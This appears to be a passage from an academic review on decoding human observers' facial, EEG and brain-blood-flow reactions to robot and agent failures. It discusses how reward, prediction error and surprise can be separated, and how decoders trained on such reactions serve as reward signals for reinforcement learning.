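Laboratory work on mood offers one explanation of how a reaction can grow while each new event becomes less surprising. Rutledge and colleagues (2014) asked people to rate their happiness repeatedly while they gambled. As *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes the result, ratings rose after positive reward prediction errors and fell after negative ones. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* sets out the model for a task in which every outcome comes from a gamble:

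Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

The sums run over every trial j up to the present one, t. EV is the average return of the gamble the person chose, RPE is the reward prediction error, r − EV, and w₀ is the person's baseline mood. The factor γ works like the discount factor in reinforcement learning but applies to past events, so older ones count for less.

Expectation can affect happiness in the model but doesn't have to, because each trial contributes w₂r + (w₁ − w₂)EV. If the two weights are equal, the expectation cancels and happiness is a sum of rewards in which older ones count less. If w₂ is larger than w₁, a higher expectation lowers the happiness that a given reward produces.

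Repeated disappointments add up in the sum. Suppose someone thinks a voice-controlled robot has a 0.9 chance of understanding her. She values success at 1 and failure at 0, and she corrects her forecast by a fifth of each error. The last column below applies γ = 0.7 to the prediction errors and leaves out the EV term.

| Failure | Outcome value | Surprise (bits) | Prediction error | Fading sum of prediction errors |
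|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3.32 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Second | 0 | 1.84 | −0.72 | −1.35 |
| Third | 0 | 1.24 | −0.58 | −1.52 |

Confusion could track the values in the third column, and frustration those in the last. That would fit what the children, the adults and the crash-cart users did, but none of those studies tested it, and the numbers here are illustrative. With a shorter memory, the sum would stop growing sooner, and at γ = 0.3 it would be smaller after the third failure than after the first.

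Psychologists disagree about which prediction error determines how good or bad people feel. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* reports that reward prediction errors alone determined this, and that expectations and outcomes themselves had a negligible effect. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed the probability prediction error, which depends on whether a person won and how likely she had thought a win was, and not the reward prediction error. If that holds for spectators, a two-dollar delivery and a ten-dollar delivery would please an observer equally when she thought them equally likely, and a decoder trained on her reactions could not recover the size of the reward.

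Exam results give the clearest evidence from outside the laboratory. Villano and colleagues had students predict their grade after each midterm, then asked about their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours after they saw the result. They chose their model using 93 students and tested it on another 156. In the test group, the difference between the actual and predicted grade had an estimated effect of 3.10 on positive feelings. The grade itself had an estimated effect of 0.21, which was indistinguishable from zero. For negative feelings, the estimates were −2.69 for the difference and −0.69 for the grade, whose effect was small but reliable.

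The effect of a prediction error on positive feelings took more than six hours to fall by half, and the effect on negative feelings took more than eight. The first visible reaction to a mistake by the coffee robot was over in about ten seconds. A feeling can apparently last far longer than any reaction a camera would pick up, and an observer may come to the next event in a mood left over from something else.

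All of these people were rating their own results. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing* reports that when unsigned surprise was higher, spectators' pupils were wider and they enjoyed the game more. People may want to be surprised when they watch sport, but most do not when they order a coffee. Wide pupils could therefore accompany pleasure in one setting and annoyance in another.

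### Reactions that begin before the failure

Some reactions start before the outcome. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) showed people short online videos, 40 of a human or machine failing and 6 of a task going well, while webcams recorded them. Unlike the coffee customers, these people only watched. The dataset contains 2,452 reactions from 54 people.

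When a failure was predictable, as with a robot that rocked back and forth before falling, reactions began before the fall and built up slowly. Suppose an observer values the robot staying upright at 1 and falling at 0. She first gives it a 0.9 chance of staying upright, and the rocking lowers that to 0.3. Her forecast drops by 0.6 while the robot is still standing and by another 0.3 when it falls, so two thirds of the prediction error comes before the event that an experimenter would mark as the failure. The surprise of the fall is 0.51 bits, compared with 3.32 if it had come without warning.

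This rules out a reaction that comes only after the outcome, but it leaves two explanations. If the face responds to a drop in the forecast, it should relax once the forecast stops dropping, even if the forecast is still low. If it responds to the low forecast itself, the worried look should last as long as the robot seems likely to fall. A slow build-up fits either explanation if the danger grows gradually. People's reactions to a robot that rocked for ten seconds without becoming more likely to fall would distinguish the two.

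The recordings are useful for this question because Bremers and colleagues asked people after each video whether events had unfolded as expected and whether the task had succeeded. They wanted to know whether people had seen a failure, but the answers also record each person's expectation separately from the outcome. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) reports a later bystander experiment with usable data from 25 people, who wore a neck-mounted camera. The early part of the reaction is missing because the researchers kept only what followed the moment of failure in the error videos.

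Bremers and colleagues saw wide differences between people. The same mistake made some laugh and others look worried, and the same person might laugh at one mishap and not at the next. They suspect that reactions depend on how closely observers relate to the person or robot that fails, and on whether they think someone is to blame. Some people never reacted. The researchers wondered whether these people had been watching, though they had asked participants to describe every video to guard against inattention.

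### Surprise that does not reach the face

A person can be paying attention and still have a blank face. *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues, 2006) reports eight experiments that led adults to expect one thing and then showed them another. Schuetzwohl and Reisenzein list the unexpected events, which included sudden changes in sights and sounds, a faked computer breakdown and the participant's own portrait at the end of a series of strangers' faces. Most of the 220 participants said they were surprised, and their behaviour was consistent with this. For example, they responded more slowly in the task they were doing.

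The textbook expression of surprise combines raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth. Only 4 to 25 per cent of people showed any of these, depending on the experiment. Those who did usually just raised their eyebrows, and nobody showed all three. Making the event more surprising, longer or more complex did not change this, nor did varying the social situation. Electrodes over the muscle that raises the brows detected hardly any movements that the video had missed. Yet most participants believed they had shown strong surprise.

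So an observer can feel an error without showing it, and asking her what her face did will not establish whether she did. If surprise appears on one face in five, a decoder that uses only the upper face will miss most of it, however well it is otherwise trained. The figure was similar for the coffee robot's customers, who looked shocked after 23 per cent of errors, although almost every error drew some reaction. Most of the other reactions were talk, laughter and movement, which depend heavily on whether other people are present. In groups, someone volunteered information aloud for 96 per cent of the errors, compared with 15 per cent when a person was alone.

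These experiments mostly used neutral surprises in a laboratory, and a robot that spills hot coffee may provoke a stronger visible reaction. The result also applies only to surprise, and disgust or amusement could be easier to see.

When surprise does affect the face, it may produce a frown rather than raised brows. In *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise*, people read trivia statements that were either easy to believe or startling. Startling statements increased activity in the corrugator, the muscle that draws the brows into a frown, but had no reliable effect on the muscles that raise the brows or the corners of the mouth. The facts were neutral, so readers had nothing to disapprove of. The researchers suggest that surprise is briefly unpleasant in itself because the new information does not fit what people know, though they accept that the unpleasantness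 might only follow the effort of making sense of it. Their sample was small.

If the effect is real, an unexpected success might also draw a frown, at least for a moment, before the smile.

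## Designing a viewing session that separates the quantities

Most reaction decoders begin with a calibration session in which people watch an agent that is usually right and occasionally wrong. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) ran a typical one in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*. Viewers read an instruction for a robot, such as moving to the right, and then saw a one-second video of it obeying or, on 11 per cent of trials, doing something else. The decoder learned to distinguish viewers' reactions to the two. Later, people commanded the robot with hand gestures, and the robot learned what the gestures meant with the decoder's output as its only reward. The decoder's balanced accuracy, which gives errors and correct actions equal weight, was 91 per cent for a simulated robot and 90 per cent for a real one.

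These scores don't show which quantity the decoder detects. Suppose a correct action is worth +1 and an error −1, and viewers have learned the error rate. An error then has a surprise of 3.18 bits and a correct action 0.17 bits. The prediction errors are −1.78 and +0.22. Each quantity takes only two values, one for errors and one for correct actions, so the correlation between any two of them is 1 or −1. If the average voltage is 2 µV after correct actions and 5 µV after errors, a response of about 1 µV per bit of surprise fits perfectly, and so does a response of −1.5 µV per unit of reward. More trials or a better classifier wouldn't help, because the two explanations predict the same voltage for every event in the session.

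*On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* points out that errors are rare in most experiments, so a theory that the brain responds to bad outcomes can fit data produced by a response to unpredicted ones. Roboticists carry the same ambiguity into training when they calibrate their decoders beforehand. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), for example, decoders trained offline supply part of the reward for a robot arm that has to reach around obstacles.

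Changing the error rate doesn't separate the quantities if the new rate applies throughout the session. When half of the actions are wrong, every event has a surprise of one bit, so surprise can't explain a difference between the responses, but reward and prediction error still rise and fall together. When most actions are wrong, surprise and prediction error correlate perfectly again, with the opposite sign.

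In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni (2018) showed 25 people a virtual arm that reached for a glass and missed it in 70 of 100 trials. The negative electrical response at the front of the head was still larger after misses. At the back of the head, the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles per second), which weakens when something draws attention, weakened more after the rare successes. That result alone could have been a response to success rather than rarity, but Pezzetta's doctoral thesis compares it with an earlier experiment by Pavone and colleagues that had 70 successes and 30 misses. In that experiment, the alpha rhythm weakened more after misses. Across the two experiments, the frontal response was larger after errors, while the alpha rhythm weakened more after whichever outcome was rarer.

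### Crossing outcome with expectation

Researchers can make this comparison within the same viewers in one session. Suppose the sorting arm succeeds 80 per cent of the time in one block and 20 per cent in another of equal length. The table lists the quantities for 100 attempts in each block, assuming viewers know the rates.

| Event | Attempts | Reward r | Expected value E | Prediction error r − E | Surprise (bits) |
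|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 80 per cent block | 80 | +1 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.32 |
| Failure, 80 per cent block | 20 | −1 | +0.6 | −1.6 | 2.32 |
| Success, 20 per cent block | 20 | +1 | −0.6 | +1.6 | 2.32 |
| Failure, 20 per cent block | 80 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.32 |

The average surprise is 0.72 bits for both successes and failures, so the correlation between outcome and surprise falls to 0. If the average response over the session differs between successes and failures, surprise alone can no longer explain it.

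Reward and prediction error are harder to separate. The variance of r is 1. E is either +0.6 or −0.6, so its variance is 0.36, and its covariance with r is also 0.36. The prediction error, r − E, therefore has a variance of 1 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.64 and a covariance with r of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Its correlation with r is 0.64/√0.64 = 0.8, so a signal that encoded only reward would look like a good measure of prediction error.

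Outcome and prediction error remain correlated even when the viewer learns during the session. In *A simple solution for model comparison in bold imaging*, Erdeniz, Rohe and colleagues (2013) simulated seven outcomes for a learner who corrected his forecast by half of each error. Outcome and prediction error correlated at 0.89, although his forecast changed a great deal.

Within each block, a success and a failure differ by 2 in both reward and prediction error, so the usual error-minus-correct subtraction also can't separate the two quantities. Researchers can see the effect of expectation only by comparing the same outcome across blocks. If the response follows prediction error, both successes and failures should draw a more positive response from viewers who expected failure.

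### Giving reward and expected value separate weights

Zhang, Lengersdorff and colleagues (2020), in *Using reinforcement learning models in social neuroscience*, recommend a stricter test. The analyst does not enter the prediction error as a single predictor but splits it into its two parts and estimates a weight for each. With surprise added, the model of the response on each trial is

response = b₀ + b₁r + b₂E + b₃S

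where S is the surprise. A signal of plain reward has a positive b₁ and a b₂ of zero. A signal of prediction error needs a positive b₁ and a negative b₂. (If the recorded quantity falls when things go well, as a frown does, both signs flip, but they must still be opposite.) A signal of surprise gives a weight only to S, which in the crossed design has no correlation with the other two predictors.

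Zhang and colleagues illustrate the test with blood-flow data from the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that responds to reward. The outcome had a weight of 0.230 and the expected value had a weight of −0.033, and both were reliable. The signs fit a prediction error, but a pure prediction error would also give weights of equal size if both predictors were in the same units, and here one is seven times the other. Part of the gap may come from how the predictors were scaled or from mistakes in estimating what people expected. Noise in a predictor usually shrinks its weight, so a badly measured expectation can make a prediction error look like plain reward.

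An alternative is to compare whole models. Erdeniz and colleagues simulated two brain regions, one whose activity was 80 per cent outcome and 20 per cent prediction error, and one with the proportions reversed. When they tested each predictor alone, it seemed to explain both regions. They could tell the regions apart correctly when they compared the predictors with each other, either by their weights in a joint model or by how much variation each left unexplained on its own. But comparing whole models always ranks one model first, even when the signal is a mixture or both models are poor, so the separate weights from a joint model are more informative about what a decoder's output contains.

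Block rates also affect how precisely a session can estimate b₂. With success rates of p and 1 − p and E = ±m, where m = 2p − 1, the precision is proportional to m²(1 − m²). This product is 0.13 for blocks of 70 and 30 per cent, 0.23 for 80 and 20, and 0.15 for 95 and 5. It peaks at 0.25 with blocks of about 85 and 15 per cent. Milder blocks move expectations too little, and in more extreme ones outcome and expectation nearly always agree.

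Blocks differ in more than what viewers expect. People who have watched an arm drop cans for ten minutes may be bored or irritated, which would shift their responses to successes and failures alike, just as a change in expectation would. A safer design shows two arms of different colours, one reliable and one not, in random order. Viewers then expect different results from each arm, while their mood and tiredness are on average the same for both.

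### Payoffs, unlucky choices and the observer's stake

When the payoff is fixed, as in the example of the single can, the size of the prediction error rises with surprise, but varying the payoff separates them. Suppose some cans are worth ±1 and others ±5, and a label shows the viewer each can's value before the arm moves. A likely success with a five-point can has a prediction error of +2.0 and a surprise of 0.32 bits. An unlikely success with a one-point can has a smaller error, +1.6, but a much greater surprise, 2.32 bits. Varying the payoff also tests whether viewers care about the amount at all, which Blain and Rutledge's results on happiness put in doubt.

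A few attempts whose result viewers already know are also useful. If viewers learn beforehand that the next video shows a drop, the drop still has a reward of −1, but its prediction error and surprise are both zero. Such attempts test the condition in Talmi and colleagues' account that all fully expected outcomes must draw the same response.

To separate the quality of a choice from its result, the session needs good choices that fail and poor ones that succeed. Suppose viewers know that the arm delivers the can 80 per cent of the time when it grips the middle and 50 per cent of the time when it grips the rim. With rewards of +1 for a delivery and −1 for a drop, the action values are 0.6 and 0. The arm should sometimes grip the middle and drop the can, and sometimes grip the rim and deliver it. For a given grip, a reaction that tracks the advantage of the choice will be the same whether or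 not the can arrives.

If the arm nearly always picks the better grip, however, a poor choice is also an unexpected one, so quality and rarity are confounded again, one step earlier, at the choice of grip. Crossing the two again separates them, with the arm taking the middle grip 80 per cent of the time in one condition and the rim equally often in the other.

| Grip the viewer sees | Advantage over the best policy | Advantage over the arm's current policy | Surprise at the grip (bits) |
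|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, arm usually takes the middle | 0 | +0.12 | 0.32 |
| Rim, arm usually takes the middle | −0.6 | −0.48 | 2.32 |
| Middle, arm usually takes the rim | 0 | +0.48 | 2.32 |
| Rim, arm usually takes the rim | −0.6 | −0.12 | 0.32 |

For a viewer who knows both the grips and the arm's habits, the advantage over the current policy equals the reward prediction error at the moment of the grip. The session can't separate the two unless viewers hold mistaken beliefs about the arm, but it can show whether they judge the arm against its own habits or against the best it could do.

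Every viewer should have the same stake throughout the session. Marco-Pallarés and colleagues found that the response reversed when viewers profited from a gambler's losses. Paying each viewer in proportion to the arm's score makes a drop much more likely to be bad news for them. Telling viewers that they share the agent's points, as Vahedi and colleagues did, may not be enough.

### Finding out what the observer expected

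The calculations so far assume that viewers expect what the designer intended, but the shell-game experiment shows that this assumption can be far from true. Albrecht and Bellebaum checked viewers' expectations by asking them to predict the player's choice on separate trials. They excluded these trials from the EEG analysis, so answering couldn't affect the measured brain response.

Their method has two limits that a robot study can avoid. With 12 answers per condition, the standard error of one person's estimate is 12 to 14 percentage points, which is large when the difference between conditions may be 35 points. A choice between two options also hides the strength of a belief, because someone who thinks success 60 per cent likely and someone who thinks it 95 per cent likely may give the same answer every time. Asking for a probability from 0 to 100 gives more information per question. The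 question must be about what the viewer thinks will happen, since a rating of the robot's skill or of her trust in it measures something else.

Nobody can ask before every attempt, so a learning model has to fill in the forecasts between questions. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, and Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure for people's choices, and it carries over to a viewer's forecasts with small changes:

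1. Choose a starting forecast. Zhang and colleagues suggest a value midway between the possible outcomes, which here means a 0.5 chance of success. For a robot with a reputation, it is better to estimate the starting point for each viewer.
2. Pick a learning rate α and run through the attempts in the order the viewer saw them, correcting the forecast after each by a fraction α of the error.
3. Compare the model's forecasts with the viewer's answers, and repeat with other values of α and of the starting point until the mismatch is as small as possible. Trying several initial guesses guards against a search that stops at a merely local best fit.
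4. Fit all viewers together, on the assumption that their learning rates come from one distribution. This pulls in extreme estimates from people who gave few or erratic answers.
5. Use the fitted model to calculate each viewer's expected value, prediction error and surprise on every attempt, and enter these in the analysis of the recordings.

Before recording anyone, the designer can simulate viewers with known learning rates, fit the model to their simulated answers and check whether it recovers those rates. If it doesn't, the session has too few questions or too little variation. After recording, Zhang and colleagues advise checking that the fitted model can reproduce the actual answers, since even the best of several models may fit poorly.

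Viewers must give answers of some kind, so that the analyst can estimate their expectations separately from their reactions. Vahedi and colleagues used the choices that viewers made in the test blocks, and the best-fitting version of their model had separate learning rates for wins and losses. Zhang and colleagues note that some researchers without choice data have fitted learning models to pupil size or skin conductance. That would be circular in a study of what a reaction encodes, because the reaction would help to determine the expectation it is then tested against.

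The learning model matters most after the success rate changes. Suppose a viewer moves from the 80 per cent block to the 20 per cent block. With α at 0.2, her forecast of success will on average have fallen to 0.26 after ten attempts. With α at 0.05, it will still be 0.56, and it will take about 50 attempts to reach 0.25. An analysis that used the block's nominal rate would misstate the slow learner's expectation for much of the block. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge warn that a learning rate near zero produces an expected value that hardly changes. Reward and prediction error then correlate almost perfectly again, however well the designer has crossed the blocks.

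### Allowing for delays

An EEG analysis needs the moment when the viewer could first see what was happening. In Pezzetta and colleagues' animation, the arm moved identically for 700 ms in every trial, then either continued to the glass or veered off for the last 300 ms. They aligned the recordings to the point where the paths diverged and found the frontal difference 300 to 400 ms later. In a task where errors become visible at different times, aligning to the start of the movement would blur the average.

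The moment is rarely this clear with real robots. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) recorded people who let go of a joystick when they thought a moving robot arm would hit a wine glass. Their decoder was right 83 per cent of the time when the researchers supplied the moment of release and 70 per cent when it had to scan the signal continuously. On average, it detected the response 0.76 seconds after the release.

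Facial and blood-flow recordings need more time between outcomes. The facial reactions that Cui and colleagues recorded spread over about six and a half seconds around an event, so reactions to outcomes closer together than that will overlap. Zhang and colleagues measured the blood-flow effects 3 to 7 seconds after the outcome. Analysts usually handle this delay by blurring each predictor with the typical shape of the blood-flow response, as Erdeniz and colleagues did. But if the result always follows the grip by the same short interval, the blurred predictors for the two events will be nearly identical. Varying the interval from one attempt to the next helps separate them. At ten seconds per attempt, the 200 attempts in the first table take 33 minutes, before adding payoffs or grips.

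### How a failed session looks in the data

Viewers may stop believing in a difference between the two arms, or learn it only halfway through. Their stated forecasts will then converge or cross over, and their response to the same event will change between the start and end of the session. If the analysis assumes fixed expectations, b₂ shrinks towards zero and the result resembles plain reward. Batzianoulis and colleagues divided their calibration into tenths and found no trend in how often people released the joystick (a correlation of 0.037 with time). This is a useful check that people kept applying the same standard, but their brain responses could still have weakened. Comparing those responses across the tenths would show whether they did.

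**Inattentive observers.** An observer who isn't watching produces a flat response to every event, which could be mistaken for evidence that the signal encodes nothing. Simple questions about what just happened help detect inattention. Pezzetta and colleagues asked after a tenth of the trials whether the arm had taken the glass, and Vahedi and colleagues asked which option the player had chosen or whether he had won. Wrong answers and identical forecasts for both arms together point to inattention. If the answers are right and the forecasts differ as they should, a flat response is a real finding.

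A session with too few rare events gives noisy averages, since an average of 20 trials is twice as noisy as an average of 80. Noise widens the margin of error and also tends to make the highest or lowest point of a curve more extreme, so a measure based on peaks can show a larger response to rare events even when the true responses are equal. Pezzetta and colleagues used the average voltage in a fixed window and drew a subset of the common misses to match the number of successes, then confirmed the result with all the trials. A weight that changes direction when the analyst drops a few trials, or compares one half of the viewers with the other, is also a warning sign. Decoders trained on such data can look better than they are. If 11 per cent of trials are errors, a program that always answers "correct" is right 89 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 per cent.

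## Choosing the label a decoder is trained on

The designer labels each stretch of the recorded reactions, and the decoder learns to reproduce those labels. A poor choice of label is hard to notice, because a decoder can score well on reward labels while responding to another quantity that rose and fell with reward during the session.

Two projects each tried several labels on its own set of reactions. Cui and colleagues tried seven on recordings of faces. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tried three on measurements of blood flow in the front of the brain.

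### Reward labels from a driving game

Cui and colleagues collected their training data with Robotaxi, a game in which a yellow bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid. Picking up a passenger earns 6 points, hitting a roadblock loses 1 and hitting a parked car loses 5. Every other move earns nothing. When the bus reaches an object, the object disappears and another of the same kind appears elsewhere two moves later.

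Seventeen people, most of them computer science students, first drove a bus themselves to learn the rules, then watched three sessions each. They started with 12 dollars in poker chips, paid 4 dollars to lease a bus for each session, and gained or lost a dollar for every point the bus scored. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research, so participants had no reason to coach the bus.

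Each time the bus reached an object, it picked one of three plans at random: head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. At every move it also had a 10 per cent chance of picking again, so that it would occasionally change course and violate people's expectations. A third of these picks return the same plan, so the plan changed on about one move in fifteen.

This policy makes the three events roughly equally common. Their average reward is (6 − 1 − 5)/3 = 0, and each has a surprise of about 1.58 bits for an observer who has learned how the bus behaves but can't see where it is heading. A decoder therefore can't separate good events from bad ones by detecting rarity, which is a clear improvement on sessions with 11 per cent errors. But this observer expects a reward of 0 on average, so her reward prediction error equals the reward, and the labels match both exactly. Real observers could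 see the bus turn towards a parked car, so part of their prediction error must have come before the crash.

The decoder itself works in four steps:

1. OpenFace 2.0 measures the face and head in each of 30 video frames per second.
2. The program merges runs of consecutive frames by keeping the highest value of each feature, so a brief frown is not averaged away.
3. A neural network takes thirteen merged frames, starting at the event, and processes face and head movement separately before combining them.
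4. It outputs three probabilities, for +6, −1 and −5. During training it pays a penalty for choosing the wrong reward and a further one for getting the sign wrong.

Two of the researchers also marked gestures by hand in the same stretch of video, without seeing the game. The network was trained to predict these gestures as an auxiliary task, to help it find useful features in a small set of recordings.

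This scheme labels only moments with a non-zero reward. The sudden changes of plan were meant to provoke reactions, but turning away from a passenger earns 0, so those reactions enter the training data only if they last until the bus reaches something with a non-zero reward.

### What the faces revealed about reward

Before relying on a network, six of the researchers tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward themselves. They watched each observer's face beside a version of the game in which coloured blocks hid the objects. They scored their rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Guessing gives 0 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

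The six averaged 0.21, which amounts to ordering 60 per cent of the pairs correctly. The best scored 0.57, or 78 per cent of pairs, and was the only one reliably better than guessing. The worst scored −0.18. So the faces carried information about reward, but most of the experiment's designers could not read it reliably.

The marked gestures help explain the difficulty. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, about a second and a half later. Smiles matched neither, although several earlier projects had treated every smile as approval. Reactions to losing 1 dollar and losing 5 also looked very similar. A spectator's face may show that something bad happened without showing how bad it was, which would be consistent with Blain and Rutledge's finding that happiness followed the probability of winning and not the amount.

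The network's output for a single event is weak evidence, so Cui and colleagues combined its outputs over many events. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object, and the program starts by giving each the same probability, about 0.17. Suppose the bus picks up a passenger and, from the observer's reaction, the network gives probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. The program multiplies the probability of each assignment by the network's probability for the reward that assignment gives to passengers, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The two assignments that make passengers worth +6 rise to 0.25 each. If the network gives the same probabilities after a second pickup, those two rise to 0.33 each, and the two that make passengers worth −5 fall to 0.05 each.

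The network was tested on one session it had not seen from each of the 17 observers. Its most probable assignment ranked the objects better than guessing (p = 0.0024). Without the auxiliary task, the network still beat guessing, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207). Unsigned surprise is an unlikely explanation because the three events were about equally rare. Reward and prediction error both remain possible because they rank the events in the same order here.

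In a further test, the bus used observers' reactions to update its probabilities as it went, and drove according to the most likely assignment. Ten friends of the researchers, none of whom had contributed training data, each watched one session at home. The bus did better than random driving in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the most probable assignment at the end was one that leads to the best driving, but the program had become confident that passengers were worth the most in only three. The observers were unpaid and had not practised, which probably made their reactions follow the score less closely.

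As the bus learns, its observer's expectations also change, so each additional passenger produces a smaller prediction error. Cui and colleagues say that these changing expectations probably influence reactions, but their decoder ignores them. Single sessions provide too little data to show how much they matter.

### From the driving game to the sorting arm

Fourteen of the 17 observers also watched the sorting arm. The arm followed eight scripted trajectories, each earning +2, −1 or nothing, and each person saw seven of them. The researchers retrained the Robotaxi decoder to classify events only as good or bad. People seemed to respond to whole movements, so the researchers averaged the decoder's output over each trajectory and then over observers, and ranked the trajectories by the result.

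The ranking carried over to the new task, agreeing with the true returns at τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034). Three of the four trajectories that involved a can had the highest scores. But the level of the scores did not carry over. They ranged only from 0.045 to 0.163, so a cut-off at 0.5 would have classified every trajectory as bad.

The evidence is promising but thin, since it rests on eight trajectories and on people whose faces were already in the training data. It also doesn't show whether the decoder detected the value of the result or the quality of the choice, because going for a can was both the right choice and the only way to earn money. Trials in which a can slipped from a good grip would have separated bad luck from a poor choice, but the researchers removed any recording in which the arm departed from its script, for example by failing to grasp an object.

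### Six other labels, and why they failed

The appendix to the same paper reports an attempt to train the decoder on other quantities. V* is the value of a state under the best policy, V^b is its value if the bus keeps following its own erratic policy, and s′ is the next state.

| Label | Definition | Meaning in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Best-policy action value | Q* = R + V*(s′) | Return if a perfect driver takes over after this move |
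| Own-policy action value | Q^b = R + V^b(s′) | Return if the bus carries on as before |
| Optimality | 1 if the move is the best available, otherwise 0 | Whether a perfect driver would have made the move |
| Advantage over the best policy | Q* − V* | What the move costs a perfect driver |
| Advantage over the bus's policy | Q^b − V^b | How the move compares with the bus's average |
| "Surprise" | Q^b − Q* | Discussed below |

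None of them worked. As soon as the network began to fit its training data, its errors on other recordings grew, and it never did better than always predicting the average label.

Cui and colleagues suspect a problem they call time-aliasing, in which nearly identical inputs have different labels. Suppose the decoder receives six seconds of video and the bus moves every half second. The windows for two consecutive moves then share five and a half seconds, so they look almost the same. Now suppose the bus makes a good move, turns away from a passenger, then makes another good move, with advantages of 0, −3 and 0. The network can't tell the three windows apart, so its best prediction is the average label, −1, for all three. Its mean squared error is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, which equals the variance of the labels. The real networks also learned to predict the mean.

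Reward labels avoid this problem because objects are usually several moves apart and the decoder was trained only at the moments when the bus reached one. If it had been asked to predict the reward of every move, the move just before the bus reached a passenger would have had the label 0 and almost the same video as the next move, labelled +6. The choice of moments therefore favoured reward in the comparison, whatever the face encodes.

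There are three other reasons not to take the failure as evidence that facial reactions carry no information about these quantities. Three sessions of 200 moves from 17 people give about 10,000 moves, most of them heavily overlapping, which is very little data for detecting a faint signal. The labels were also approximate, because the program computed the best policy as if the objects on the map never disappeared or returned, and used a discount factor suited to an endless game. Most importantly, none of the six labels in the table includes the observer's forecast, so her face could have tracked her own prediction error perfectly and still matched all six badly.

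A fairer test would compare the labels at the same well-spaced moments. Changes of plan would suit this, because a turn away from a passenger has a reward of 0 but a negative advantage, and a sensible observer would probably also see it as bad news. Alternatively, a study could give each movement a single label, the sum of the advantages along it, so that neighbouring windows no longer have competing labels.

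The label called "surprise" deserves a separate explanation because its name is misleading. Both action values contain the reward R, so it cancels in the subtraction:

S = [R + V^b(s′)] − [R + V*(s′)] = V^b(s′) − V*(s′)

(The appendix prints V* in both action values, presumably a misprint, since that would make S zero for every move.) S measures how many points the bus will lose from here on by driving worse than a perfect driver. If a perfect driver could expect 20 points from the next state and the bus can expect 2, S is −18, whether the bus has just collected a passenger or hit a parked car. S can never be positive, because no policy beats the best one.

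S does not include the observer's own probabilities. The next crash would get the same label whether the observer had watched the bus collect ten passengers in a row or had just sat down. Failure to predict S is therefore not evidence about whether faces show surprise.

### Labels from expert play

Santaniello and Russell's group recorded 25 people with a headband over the prefrontal cortex, using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen with light. The three tasks were placing a cube on a mark with a simulated robot arm, landing a spacecraft between two flags (Lunar Lander), and flying a bird through gaps between pipes (Flappy Bird). Each person completed three or four of six conditions, watching an agent in some and controlling one in others.

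In the watching conditions, the agent began each episode playing nearly perfectly, but it might switch to poor play at some point and continue that way until the episode ended. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same group, puts the probability of a switch at about 0.3. The researchers call the moment of the switch the point of failure. They labelled each stretch of brain signal by what the agent was doing at the end of that stretch. They used three kinds of label: good or bad play; good, poor or worst-case play; and a continuous measure of distance from expert play.

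The decoders' average F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 67 per cent for two classes and 46 per cent for three, compared with 50 and 33 for guessing. The table shows scores in the watching conditions for people whose other recordings were in the training data and for people with no recordings in it.

| Task watched | Two classes, familiar people | Two classes, new people | Three classes, familiar people | Three classes, new people |
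|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

With new people, only the robot arm's two-class score was above chance. Calibrating on a fifth of the new person's data raised the two-class scores to between 0.52 and 0.57. The difference between familiar and new people was sharpest for the continuous label. In the watching conditions, the decoder explained 77 per cent of that label's variation for familiar people, but it failed for new people.

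Differences between brains may fully explain why decoders do worse on a new person. But the windows lasted five to seven seconds and started only one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their signal. If some of these neighbours were in the training data and others in the test data, a decoder could do well by matching signal from the same moment, an advantage it would lose with a new person. Assigning whole episodes to either training or test data would show whether this overlap contributed.

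### What else changes at the point of failure

The researchers meant the point of failure to mark a drop in the quality of the agent's actions, but much else changes at the same time.

| What changes | How it changes in the watching conditions |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The spacecraft crashes or misses the flags, or the cube ends up in the wrong place |
| Observer's forecast | Falls as soon as she sees that the agent is in trouble |
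| Surprise | 1.74 bits for a failure, against 0.51 for none, if she has learned that three episodes in ten go wrong |
| Movement | The failing arm either glides to the wrong spot or jerks, and may drop or throw the cube |
| Time since the episode began | Worst-case Flappy Bird episodes end within five pipes, while good ones pass fifteen |
| Attention | Participants called watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird "boring", and a sudden failure may wake them up |

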